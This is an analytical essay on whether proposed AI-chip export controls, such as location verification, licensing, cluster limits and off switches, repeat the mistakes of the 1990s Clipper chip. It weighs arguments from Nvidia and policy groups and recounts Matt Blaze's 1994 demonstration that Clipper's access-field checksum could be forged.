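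The guarantee processor would have access to almost everything the AI chip did, but it could report much less. For example, a developer might have to show that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing. The guarantee processors in its data centre could add up the computing they had each recorded and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. An inspector could check the signature without learning the total or seeing the model.

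Owners could use the device just to prove things of this kind, or it could also enforce rules. The power to set those rules might belong to the owner alone or to a group of states acting together. For example, five states could agree to allow training runs above a certain size only with the consent of any three. The guarantee processors would measure each run and block it at the limit until they had three valid signatures. No single state could approve or veto a large run.

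The rules would change through software updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring regular updates, for example every three months, and blocking any chip that misses one. This would keep the device's security current, but it would also let whoever controlled the updates shut chips down by withholding updates. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it, but they would also need to monitor the factories to be sure the finished devices matched it.

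### What is on sale and what is still research

Location verification is the furthest along. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary working version for the H100 and think a full system could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also expressed confidence that the method would work, but estimated that it would take two to four years. The chip industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company, a member of the association, could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report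 Says* (2026).

By then Nvidia was already offering customers software that can do part of what the controls would require. On 30 November 2026 it announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, covered more than 100,000 chips. That makes it hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible, though a tool for cooperative customers does not have to withstand smugglers' attempts to defeat it.

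Parts of the other controls exist in ordinary products. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, and many computers refuse to start if their basic software lacks a valid signature. Both resemble offline licensing, but neither measures how much AI computing a customer does. The H100 can count its own operations, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that its counters are meant for finding faults and that software can access them, which makes them weak evidence against a determined owner.

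The H100 also has circuits that encrypt data travelling between the chip and its server. A secure limit on clusters would probably need similar circuits for the direct links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues expected that later chips might include them anyway, to protect valuable AI models from theft. But the limit itself and a safe way to change it remain research problems.

Nvidia, the leading manufacturer of AI chips, says its chips have no feature that would let the company or anyone else disable them remotely, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Petrie's security blocks use standard kinds of circuit, but a manufacturer would have to design them into a new generation of chips.

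FlexHEG is also a research proposal. Its designers are confident that some version is possible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex their rules can be. Ansari classes both flexHEG and the embedded off switch as designs for secure on-chip metering, and says that whole category needs further research because it has no working prototypes. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the world's chips would have the feature. Manufacturers keep selling chips without it. Owners can install new software on those chips, but cannot add thousands of security blocks or a sealed enclosure, because these have to be built into the hardware.

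### Clipper and the four designs compared

The table leaves out flexHEG because its rules would determine what it revealed and who could stop the chip.

| Design | What it reveals | To whom | Can someone stop the device working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | The chip's number and, with the unit key, the content of calls | Investigators who certify a lawful wiretap to both escrow agents | No |
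| Location verification | The chip's identity and the area it must be in | The operator of the landmark servers, and officials who receive its reports | No, unless the designer adds a location lock |
| Offline licensing | The chip's number and roughly how much the owner uses it | The licence provider | Yes, by refusing renewal, once the current licence runs out |
| Cluster limits | The identities of connected chips | Other chips in the cluster, and a regulator if it requires reports | A lower cap can cut connections, but each chip still works alone |
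| Off switch | Random numbers sent with requests for permission | The authoriser | Yes, by refusing permission, once the allowance runs out or the chip loses power |

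## The case that AI chip controls repeat the Clipper mistake

Nvidia compared built-in chip controls to Clipper in an August 2025 post, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber. Critics of location checks had been mentioning Clipper since at least May, when AI Frontiers reported it. Reber used the comparison to argue against built-in controls in general.

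He was writing for Beijing as well as Washington. Chinese regulators had just accused Nvidia of hiding a backdoor in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, and Representative Bill Foster wanted American chips that would not start in places where they were not allowed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* presented the post as a response to both. Nvidia had a commercial interest in responding, since it had only recently regained permission to sell the H20 in China, and few Chinese customers would want a chip that Washington could switch off.

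Nvidia says researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with its software. It also says the system created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and that users lost confidence simply because the government had a way in. Reber concludes that kill switches and backdoors create "single points of failure" and violate basic security practice.

Reber's claim about flaws is imprecise. The flaw that Blaze published in 1994 let callers use Clipper's encryption while keeping the government out, but it did not let strangers listen to calls. It is good evidence that a built-in control can fail at its job, but much weaker evidence that the control endangers its users. The claim about central weaknesses is better supported. A thief who got the family key and both escrow agents' collections of key halves could have decrypted calls from any Clipper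 telephone. Reber cites no such theft, but he claims only that the design made one possible. The comments that NIST collected in 1993 were hostile, which fits his claim about confidence.

### The argument step by step

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. Security engineers try to avoid one by using several independent safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. An attacker who gains control of a kill switch bypasses all of those safeguards.

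Reber leaves some of his steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A built-in control gives someone other than the owner a power over the chip that the owner cannot remove.
2. The control may contain a flaw, or its operators may lose their keys, so an attacker could gain the same power.
3. Every chip has the same control, so an attacker who succeeds once can succeed almost everywhere.
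4. Customers know this and trust the chips less, even if no attack ever happens.
5. These costs outweigh whatever the control achieves, and governments have other ways to reach the same goal.

Therefore governments should not require built-in controls.

Reber uses Clipper to support the steps in his argument that concern attackers and trust. He supports his weighing of drawbacks and benefits with little more than the remark that governments have many other tools.

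Reber also appeals to Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities discovered in computer processors. Governments and industry worked together to eliminate them, and Reber says the law likewise requires companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them. The comparison will persuade only readers who already regard a chip-based control as a vulnerability, because Spectre and Meltdown were mistakes useful only to attackers, whereas export officials have a use for a location check.

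Reber is concerned with attacks by hackers and hostile states. O'Gara and colleagues, who study these controls and think designers can protect them against abuse, bring up Clipper because the government in charge could misuse them. Officials could use a reporting feature to obtain sensitive information, or an enforcement feature to disrupt legitimate AI work. O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would add to existing digital surveillance.

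### Which objections apply to which controls

Reber groups kill switches with backdoors. Opponents of the Chip Security Act often extend his reasoning to location checks, though not all of the objections apply to those checks.

| Objection | Clipper | Location verification | Offline licensing and off switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added technology may contain a flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider could read the user's data | Yes | No | No |
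| An outsider could stop the device | No | No, without a location lock | Yes |
| The public does not know the feature exists | No | No | No |
| Buyers may distrust the product | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any added code can have a bug, but the harm depends on what the code can do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law points out that American and allied governments, armed forces and utilities use the same chips that are sold abroad. An enemy who exploited a location check might find out where their chips are. Older chips could keep the weakness even after regulators updated the rules. The center also warns that attackers could use the check to get in and disable the chips entirely. They would need a bug that reached well beyond the check itself, because code that only signs a reply has no command for stopping a chip. Such a bug is possible, but it is also possible in the ordinary software that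 Nvidia already supplies.

Licensing and off switches create a risk that an outsider could stop the chip. Cluster limits do so to a lesser extent, because an outsider could cut a chip's connections. Even without an attacker, every chip that depended on the authoriser's servers would stop if those servers failed for longer than the licences lasted. A failure of the servers behind a location check would cause officials to lose information, but the chips would keep working.

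Reber's examples also illustrate this danger. He lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars that contain Nvidia processors. Most of them would probably fall outside the Act. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the bill covers data-centre chips and excludes consumer hardware and "edge devices" (equipment that does its computing outside a data centre). The bill would still cover a supercomputer.

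Reber's claim that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor does not fit either Clipper or the Act well. The White House announced Clipper publicly, although the chip's cipher was secret, and Congress is debating the Act in public.

Clipper's whole purpose was to provide access to data, which a location check does not do. A later version of the bill may narrow that difference. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body whose members sell chips, data centres and cloud services, writes in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the latest text raises the possibility of "workload verification methods". He fears that companies would have to tell the government what tasks American chips are running. Such a report could reveal far less than a decrypted telephone call but, unlike a location check, it would concern what the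 customer is doing.

### Software that the owner can refuse

Advocates of location checks often point to phones, which their owners can find or erase remotely. Reber replies that these are optional software features under the user's control, while a hardwired kill switch is "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He compares the kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the customer should not be driving.

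His distinction combines three differences that do not always occur together: whether the feature is software or hardware, whether it is optional, and who controls it. For example, a law could make a software feature mandatory by requiring every owner to install location software.

The difference between software and hardware matters most when a flaw needs fixing. Nvidia could fix faulty location software on chips it had already sold, but not a faulty circuit. Clipper's designers had the same problem because they had built the cipher and the access field into the chip.

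Who controls the feature matters most for smuggling. Someone whose phone has been stolen wants to find it, but a smuggler does not want anyone to find the chips and would refuse a location check that was truly optional. If a control is acceptable only when the owner can refuse it, no acceptable control will work on the owners whom export officials worry about. Reber would probably agree, since he wants governments to use other means.

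Nvidia's own location software is acceptable by his standard. The company called it a "customer-installed software agent" in a statement quoted by TRT World, and it estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes it as opt-in. The technique is close to the one the Act's supporters recommend. Nvidia would be unlikely to offer the software to customers if it thought the code itself was a gift to hackers, so its case against a location mandate must rest mainly on compulsion. Compulsion does affect security somewhat, because the operator of a sensitive facility can choose not to install optional software.

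### From a location check to an off switch

In his article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, Luke O'Grady thinks that a location mandate would lead to something stronger. He applies the Clipper precedent to location checks, offline licensing, cluster limits and off switches, although the bill requires only location checks. He links these checks to the other features through a study that the bill would order. The Senate version would require the Departments of Commerce and Defense to examine ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

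The timetable gives his worry some support. According to CSIS, the location requirement would take effect within 180 days, and the government could mandate further mechanisms within two years if officials found them appropriate. In 1993, many people who wrote to NIST about Clipper similarly feared that a voluntary standard would be the first step towards a ban on other encryption.

But the clause that keeps the Act from requiring a location lock also covers kill switches, according to the text that the CAIS Action Fund quotes. Congress could still pass another law after reading the study. O'Grady's argument is therefore a prediction about future politicians, and Clipper is weak evidence for it, because the government never took the step that Clipper's critics feared.

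O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, extended the comparison from chips to AI systems. The bill he criticized, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order leading AI companies to build in mechanisms for slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems. He also writes that the Chip Security Act "mandates a kill switch for the semiconductors themselves". This claim contradicts the clause above and goes further than his earlier account, in which that Act only ordered a study.

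O'Grady concedes that the analogy has limits. Clipper threatened confidentiality because outsiders might read private messages, whereas a kill switch might let outsiders take a system offline, which threatens availability. He argues that policymakers would still be making the same mistake, deliberately creating one security problem to solve another.

Stated so broadly, the lesson would also apply to an emergency stop on a factory machine, which is a deliberate way to take the machine offline but makes it safer as long as the right people can reach it. A critic who says a kill switch is different has to show that the wrong people would probably gain control of it, or that its operators would use it badly. Clipper had no kill switch, so its history cannot settle either point.

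### Damage to trust abroad

Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma argue in their CSIS article, which the think tank supported with its general funds, that a mandate could cost American companies sales even if the mechanism worked exactly as promised. Foreign buyers would see American oversight built into the product and might choose a supplier whose government had no such law. Wessner and Sharma expect companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, even if their chips were no better, because their products would carry fewer political conditions.

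Critics offer the F-35 fighter jet as a modern parallel. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly because of concern about American control through its software. The example shows that close allies do consider this risk, though cost and a wish for strategic independence also influenced them. It also suggests that some buyers would distrust American chips with or without a location check, because the chips come from a single powerful supplier.

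Wessner and Sharma call Clipper a "historical warning". They write that it caused a global backlash, that European and Asian firms promoted their alternatives by appealing to privacy and sovereignty, and that American companies lost business. They cite no source. Only AT&T ever brought a full Clipper product to market, so few foreign customers could have had the chance to reject one. If American firms lost sales to foreign encryption in those years, export restrictions on strong ciphers seem a more likely cause.

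Flynn makes the argument without relying on Clipper. He expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free", leaving American allies to choose between faster chips and ones they believe are more private. He also calls the allies' present concerns about American technology "unfounded", which is consistent with his argument because a lost sale costs the seller the same whether or not the buyer's fear was justified. TechNet, another technology trade group, adds that many countries have strict laws on where companies may store and process data, and that uncertainty over who controls or monitors computing equipment could further divide the world's data systems.

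Better engineering can only partly solve this, since a buyer who distrusts the American government may also distrust its description of the chip. What people say about the chips also affects trust. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says that the Act provides for a remote kill switch and that the United States wanted Clipper in "all electronic devices". Neither claim is accurate, and China, as the target of the export controls, has a strong reason to make them. American critics who describe a location check as a kill switch make such claims easier to believe, and so add to the distrust they warn about.

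### Whether the controls would achieve enough

Wessner, Sharma and O'Grady also weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, which Reber mostly does not do. They argue mainly that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and a customer in China can rent computing power from an American cloud company without importing anything. A chip that fails to reply may also be legal, because large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once and some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security.

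CSIS would rather give the export bureau more investigators, post more of its staff abroad, and require cloud companies to check who their customers are. It would also have NIST review the technology before any mandate. Buyers who volunteered for verification would get easier access to American chips. ITI likewise asks Congress for more money and staff for the bureau.

These proposals weaken the case for a mandate only if they would catch the same smugglers. Additional investigators would still need to know which of many thousands of shipments to look into. A location check is meant to provide that information, though it has gaps.

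## The case that AI chip controls can avoid it

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) cited Clipper in a December 2024 working paper arguing for built-in chip controls, eight months before Nvidia cited it against them. In the paper, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri treat Clipper as one of a broad class of hardware features. They give the Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's iPhones and MacBooks, as a good example and Clipper as a bad one, because Clipper had "severe privacy and security vulnerabilities" and a backdoor that gave officials access to private data.

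If the three authors are right, Clipper's failure counts against one design but not the others. That doesn't show the others are good, and the authors admit that some controls they like may prove ineffective or counterproductive. They also give Clipper only a few sentences and cite a Gizmodo article. The case that AI chip controls differ from Clipper therefore rests on comparing what each does.

### Data, secrecy and targets

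Clipper's access field existed to expose what people said on a call, and a location check has no equivalent. The CAIS Action Fund says a check would place a chip within about 50 miles, and notes that data-centre operators already record each chip's temperature and power use. A rough location seems less sensitive than power readings, which can reveal when a developer is training a model. But operators collect those readings to run their own equipment, while a location check produces evidence for export officials.

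The location would often be less precise than 50 miles, because that precision requires a server close to the chip. A less precise location protects privacy better but makes it harder to catch smugglers near a border.

The law could require more information than the check itself reveals. Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill. It would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of each exported chip the Act covers. The record would not contain models or messages.

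Proponents also say the designs can be public. Secrecy kept Clipper's cipher out of products without escrow, but a location check would still work if everyone knew the method, as long as each chip's private key stayed secret. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing such mechanisms in full so that AI developers can see exactly what the mechanisms do, but withholding the rest of the chip's design, since publishing it could help people steal the manufacturer's technology or get around the controls. A buyer would still have to trust that the finished chip matched the published design and contained nothing else.

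The chips are also few and expensive. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. A rule limited to them would not affect telephones or home computers.

This difference is smaller than it looks. AT&T marketed its telephone device to companies too, and a company's data centre may hold the private data of millions of people. The rule might also spread to other hardware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on cheaper chips, which regulators might then want to monitor. CNAS already suggests limiting the connections between gaming chips so that buyers could not combine them for large AI jobs, which would let the government leave their export unrestricted.

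### Narrower export restrictions

As AI methods improve, developers need fewer and less powerful chips to build a model with a given dangerous ability. CNAS argues that export rules based on chip performance must therefore cover more products and more harmless buyers every year. Better information would let officials focus on suspicious buyers. Fist told Reuters that the export bureau has no idea which chips abroad it should investigate. A location check would separate chips that are very likely still where they should be from those that need a closer look.

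CNAS proposes that, for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, officials normally approve sales of chips with secure location verification and normally refuse sales of chips without it. The CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that without verification, the United States must either block sales to friendly countries, which pushes them towards Chinese suppliers, or tolerate smuggling.

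The bargain resembles Clipper's easier export terms, which gave buyers a reason to accept the chip only while other strong encryption stayed restricted. Buyers would likewise have a reason to accept an AI chip with a location check only while comparable chips without one stayed restricted.

The proposed law does not guarantee the reward either. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would report any recommendations for relaxing export rules on chips with the new mechanisms, but it would not have to relax anything. O'Gara and colleagues think officials might need extremely high confidence in the controls before rolling back existing restrictions. They think it is more feasible for the controls to keep restrictions from spreading to more countries. It is too late for that in Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries that came under licensing in November 2026, for which the US government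 would have to loosen a rule already in force.

### The Secure Enclave comparison

The Secure Enclave is a small processor, separate from the main one, that protects the keys to the owner's data. CNAS says it ensures that a device runs only legitimate operating systems and firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. This helps deter theft and keeps out unauthorised applications.

Most of this protects the owner, who loses nothing if a thief cannot use a stolen phone. An export control may instead have to restrain the owner, who paid for the chip, keeps it in a private building and would like to get rid of the control.

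Proponents can reply that owners already live with features that restrict them. An iPhone may block a program that its owner wants to run if Apple hasn't authorised it. Many video games use the trusted platform module, a security chip in the player's own computer, to prevent cheating. CNAS also mentions firms whose operating licences let them deactivate some of a chip's features remotely.

The examples differ in who makes the rule and whom it restrains:

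| Feature | Who makes the rule | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone protection against theft | Apple | A thief |
| iPhone limits on applications | Apple | The owner |
| Google's remote checks on chips in its data centres | Google, the operator | Anyone who tampers with the chips |
| Anti-cheating checks in video games | The game company | The player |
| Clipper's access field | The US government | A caller who wants to keep investigators out |
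| Location verification under the Chip Security Act | The US government | An owner who wants to move the chip to a forbidden country |

The reply is partly right, since companies do restrict what owners can do with their devices, and customers keep buying them. But none of the commercial examples involves a government rule. A customer who dislikes Apple's limits can buy another company's phone, while a foreign customer who disliked an American mandate would have to give up advanced American AI chips.

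Clipper gave outsiders access to private data, and it served the government. Apple's Secure Enclave does neither, so comparing them cannot show which of the two features buyers objected to. A location check serves the government, as Clipper did, but leaves private data alone. The comparison with Apple will therefore reassure only those who think Clipper failed because it exposed conversations, rather than because the government was behind it.

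The iPhone is also weak evidence that a control would hold up against a determined owner. CNAS says designers of commercial features do not typically plan for a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

### The privacy conditions in the workshop report

O'Gara and colleagues wrote their report after an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They use Clipper mainly as a lesson in public acceptance. In their account, the chip was not widely used because people worried about privacy and about weaknesses that could leak information. They expect researchers and the public to be sceptical of anything that sounds similar. Plans to monitor AI hardware therefore need robust protection against government abuse, or they may fail as Clipper did.

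They accept that the danger is real. They reject outright giving an agency unrestricted access to AI models and records of chip activity, because it could abuse that access in many ways. Even a well-behaved agency would attract spies, and a leak from chips used by armed forces would be especially harmful. Developers who feared leaks might also work faster to stay ahead of their rivals and take less care over safety.

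Their conditions would let a government monitor only the highest-risk hardware, and perhaps only to prevent a catastrophe or a threat to national security. For lesser harms, they suggest that a government could wait until something went wrong and then penalise the developer. A monitored chip would disclose only narrowly specified facts, to as few people as possible and ideally with its owner's knowledge and consent.

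The law would define who could see the information and what officials could do with it. O'Gara and colleagues also want judicial review of decisions, protection for whistleblowers, public reporting and a review of the rules at least once a year. Changes to the mechanism could require the agreement of several countries.

Clipper met some of these conditions. The government announced the backdoor, published the rules for releasing keys and divided each key between two agencies. But it kept the cipher secret, and its rules gave no rights to people whose calls officials decrypted improperly. The workshop's conditions are stricter than Clipper's rules, which were in force, but so far they are only recommendations.

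Two of the conditions are hard to combine with enforcement. Owners can be told about a location control, but it can't depend on their permission, because a smuggler will not consent to reporting a chip's location. The workshop report also suggests that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves, which would reduce the need to send information to regulators. That would protect privacy better than monitoring, but the chip would have to be able to block some workloads. Whoever set its rules would then have some of the power that Nvidia objects to in a kill switch.

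### Replies to Nvidia

The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and agrees with it. It argues that the Chip Security Act would not recreate Clipper for three reasons. First, a software update could add location verification to existing chips, whereas Clipper needed special hardware. Second, the software could not read anyone's data. Third, companies would run the process openly, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme.

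The point about software partly answers Reber's objection that a hardware control would be a permanent flaw. Huizenga's text supports this point because it does not direct officials to require physical changes to chips for location verification. The CAIS Action Fund goes further and quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". In Nvidia's post, that sentence begins with "optional". Without that word, the quotation omits most of the disagreement, because the Act would make some form of verification compulsory.

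The point about data is the strongest of the three for a check that only reports location. The point about openness is weaker, because the CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, and the publicly announced Clipper chip hardly had one by that definition. The fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion. But under Huizenga's version, officials could check a chip's location themselves and demand the information they needed for their register.

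Supporters also overstate what the Act says about kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" them. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the bill ensures that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. But Huizenga's text provides only that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch. The same text lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms later. A court might well read the clause as limiting that power, though Congress did not write a plain ban, as it could have.

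Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also replies to Nvidia, pointing out that timed location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the Act requires neither. It suggests that Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as the same problem because both could damage foreign customers' trust in the company. This is a plausible reading of Nvidia's post, and if it is right, a technical explanation may not satisfy the company.

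The CAIS Action Fund says that data centres that keep their machines off the internet could use on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of the chips. That avoids adding anything to the chip, but it brings back the weaknesses of inspections. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, so owners might know when to hide smuggled chips.

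### How far proponents would go

The CAIS Action Fund supports location checks and rejects kill switches. FDD Action endorses the bill, citing its protection of chip functions as one reason. CSET is more cautious. If policymakers go ahead, it would let companies choose their own verification methods for a test period before the export bureau decided whether to mandate one.

Other proposals would let a regulator or manufacturer stop a chip from working. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier report that Fist cowrote, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating if its software was out of date or if it lacked a current licence where the rules required one. The regulator or manufacturer could use this against an owner who had obtained a chip illegally or refused a legally required check.

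By December 2024, Fist and his new coauthors were recommending immediate use of location verification and more research on licensing. They wrote that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that they did not advocate one. Several governments and companies might also have to agree before a licence was issued. Owners would be safe from a sudden shutdown order, but a chip would still stop working if its licence expired.

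O'Gara and colleagues also describe using location reports to find smuggled chips and deactivate them. They present their mechanisms as tools that governments may choose whether to use. James Petrie, one of their coauthors, designed the embedded off switch. In the Transformer article, he said about location checks only that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Representative Bill Foster has moved towards a narrower position. His 2025 plan included boot restrictions, which stop a chip from starting, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. He now cosponsors a bill that does not require them.

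People who want only a location check can answer Nvidia by saying that the check gives no one the power to stop a chip. Supporters of licensing cannot say this, so they have to argue that safeguards would prevent misuse of that power.

The overlap between the groups also helps opponents who predict that a location mandate would lead to a stronger one. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that once the government had mandated the security features, "they need not be used immediately". That sentence supports the prediction better than anything in Clipper's history, although it describes a security module, not the location check now before Congress.

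## Can a chip enforce a rule against its own user?

Clipper could work only if its users could not avoid sending a genuine access field, the block of data that contained an encrypted copy of the session key. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a fairly simple program let users avoid sending one. Controls on AI chips raise the same problem, because a smuggler who owns a chip has a strong incentive to make it report a false location.

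### How Blaze got a card to test

Blaze worked for AT&T, which sold the Clipper telephone, but like most cryptographers outside the government, he was sceptical of the scheme. In his 2011 memoir, he recalls that a group from the NSA came to Bell Laboratories to answer questions. He and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, asked half-jokingly whether they could post a summary online, and the visitors agreed enthusiastically. Blaze thinks the agency must have been relieved that the summary kept to the facts, because it was reading so much criticism at the time.

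A week later the NSA invited him to its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. He came home with samples of the Capstone card, the computer version of the system. The agency asked only that he play with the card and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and agreed that he could publish his results.

Most arguments about Clipper were political or depended on classified information, but Blaze (1994) used the card to test what stopped someone from using the Skipjack cipher without giving the government a usable access field. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, he reports that he worked entirely through the card's ordinary interface, sending it access fields and noting which ones it accepted. He did not open the card or try to break the cipher.

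### Why a meaningless field could pass

The receiving chip did not have the sender's number or unit key, so it could check only the 16-bit checksum in the access field.

A user who wanted to keep the government out could not damage the encrypted session key without also changing the checksum, because the family key scrambled the whole field together and the user did not have that key. But the user could make up 128 random bits. When the receiving chip decrypted them, it would get a random chip number, 80 random bits where the session key should be, and a random checksum. Only one of the 65,536 possible checksums is right, so a meaningless field would pass once in 65,536 tries on average.

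The sender's own card contained the same check. Blaze's program generated random fields and tried them on that card until the card accepted one, then sent the accepted field with the message. The recipient's card also accepted the field and decrypted the message normally, so the recipient did not have to cooperate or know. A wiretapper would find a valid checksum, but the field would contain a meaningless chip number and no session key.

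Blaze credits Ken Shirriff, who had already suggested in an online cryptography forum in January 1994 that someone might be able to forge the checksum by trying random fields.

### Forty-two minutes

Blaze connected a prototype card to a Sun workstation and measured about 38 milliseconds for each try:

65,536 × 38 milliseconds = 2,490,368 milliseconds, or about 42 minutes

This is an average. Half of all searches would finish within 29 minutes, and one in twenty would take more than two hours. Most of the time went on communication between the computer and the card, which Blaze had not tried to speed up. He calculated that 60 cards working together would find a field in under 45 seconds.

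The search took 42 minutes, which is too long to wait for a telephone call to connect. Callers could not do it beforehand because their telephones agreed on a new session key at the start of each call. Blaze considered a shortcut, but it would not work because the family key hid the checksum inside each field. If users could have read the checksum, they could have collected a few hundred fields and a few hundred session keys and looked for a matching pair, which would have taken far fewer tries.

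A delay mattered much less for stored files. Blaze wrote a program that encrypted files and searched for a false access field in the background, and apart from the delay it worked exactly like a program that followed the rules. E-mail was an intermediate case, because a message would arrive late unless the sender had prepared session keys and false fields in advance, which was practical for someone who wrote to only a few people.

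AT&T's telephone was therefore fairly safe from the attack, and Blaze thought telephone calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The Capstone card was more exposed, because the software that controlled it ran on the user's own computer. An expert would have to write the modified software, but anyone could then install it. Blaze expected such programs to spread over the Internet, as ways around copy protection already had.

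### Whom the flaw harmed

The flaw defeated the government's access but did not expose users' messages. Skipjack remained as strong as before, and the session key stayed secret. Blaze notes that users were in one sense safer with a false field, because it removed a copy of the session key that somebody might have decrypted.

In Blaze's experiment, the only adversary was the card's own user, who did not have to tamper with the chip. The chip worked as designed, but its check was too weak. Nvidia's 2025 post gives a different impression by referring to "malicious parties" who could tamper with Clipper's software.

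### The official reply

In May 1994 someone gave a draft of Blaze's paper to the *New York Times*, which put the story at the top of its front page. Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish it, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him.

NIST replied on 2 June and issued a technical fact sheet about two weeks later. Ferguson (1994) forwarded both to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. NIST said that Blaze's methods left users' privacy intact and were too slow for telephone calls, as he had written himself. It quoted a delay of 28 minutes, the figure in his May draft.

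NIST also said that the chip's designers had understood this kind of attack from the start and accepted it. A chip that requires an error-free access field may fail to connect over a noisy line. Industry engineers therefore opposed any checksum at first, then agreed to one if the whole field was no longer than 128 bits. The designers had already lengthened the chip number from 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could number their chips without overlapping. The 32-bit chip number and the 80-bit session key left 16 bits for the checksum.

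This explanation works well for telephones, the first intended use, but less well for the card, where the NSA had used the same short checksum although a delay mattered less. NIST was also inconsistent about how hard the search was. It first wrote that a user would have to invest "substantial time and trouble", but in the fact sheet it conceded that the search was "not a formidable task" and would take less than an hour.

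NIST added that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would more likely buy a device without escrow or encrypt a call twice, as Podesta had conceded the year before. That was probably true, but it was an awkward defence of the chip because it acknowledged that people could avoid escrow in other ways.

### Repairs and what they would have cost

Blaze thought a longer checksum was the most robust repair. With 32 bits, a random field would pass only once in about 4.3 billion tries:

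2^32 × 38 milliseconds ≈ 163 million seconds, or about 5.2 years

That is the average for one card. Sixty cards would take about a month, so even 32 bits might not have stopped someone with many cards and a very important file.

The access field had no room for another 16 bits of checksum, but Blaze and Bellovin worked out that the chip could make room by leaving out 16 of the 80 bits of the encrypted session key. Investigators would then have to find the missing bits by trying all 65,536 possibilities, which fast hardware could do in a few seconds. A user who wanted to forge a field would have to try billions of possibilities.

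Every repair that Blaze considered would have cost somebody something:

| Repair | Average search on one card | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit checksum in the existing field | 5.2 years | Investigators need a few extra seconds to decrypt |
| 64-bit checksum in a longer field | About 22 billion years | Makers have to redesign chips, equipment and software |
| Each check takes two seconds | 36 hours | Honest users wait longer for every connection |
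| The device destroys itself after too many false fields | The search fails | An enemy could add noise to a line and destroy honest users' devices |
| Only trusted users can buy a device | Other users have no card to search with | The public cannot buy it, which was the point of the standard |

NIST said in June that the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the card. Blaze wrote in August that he understood the agency intended to add them to future devices. He had tested only prototypes, and he warned readers to treat his timings as a proof of concept.

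### When both users want to avoid the rule

Most of these repairs would not have stopped two users who both wanted to keep the government out. After they agreed on a session key, the receiver could have a card generate its own valid access field and load it back into the card, so the sender did not have to send one. This required no search and caused almost no delay, though a wiretapper would notice that the field was missing.

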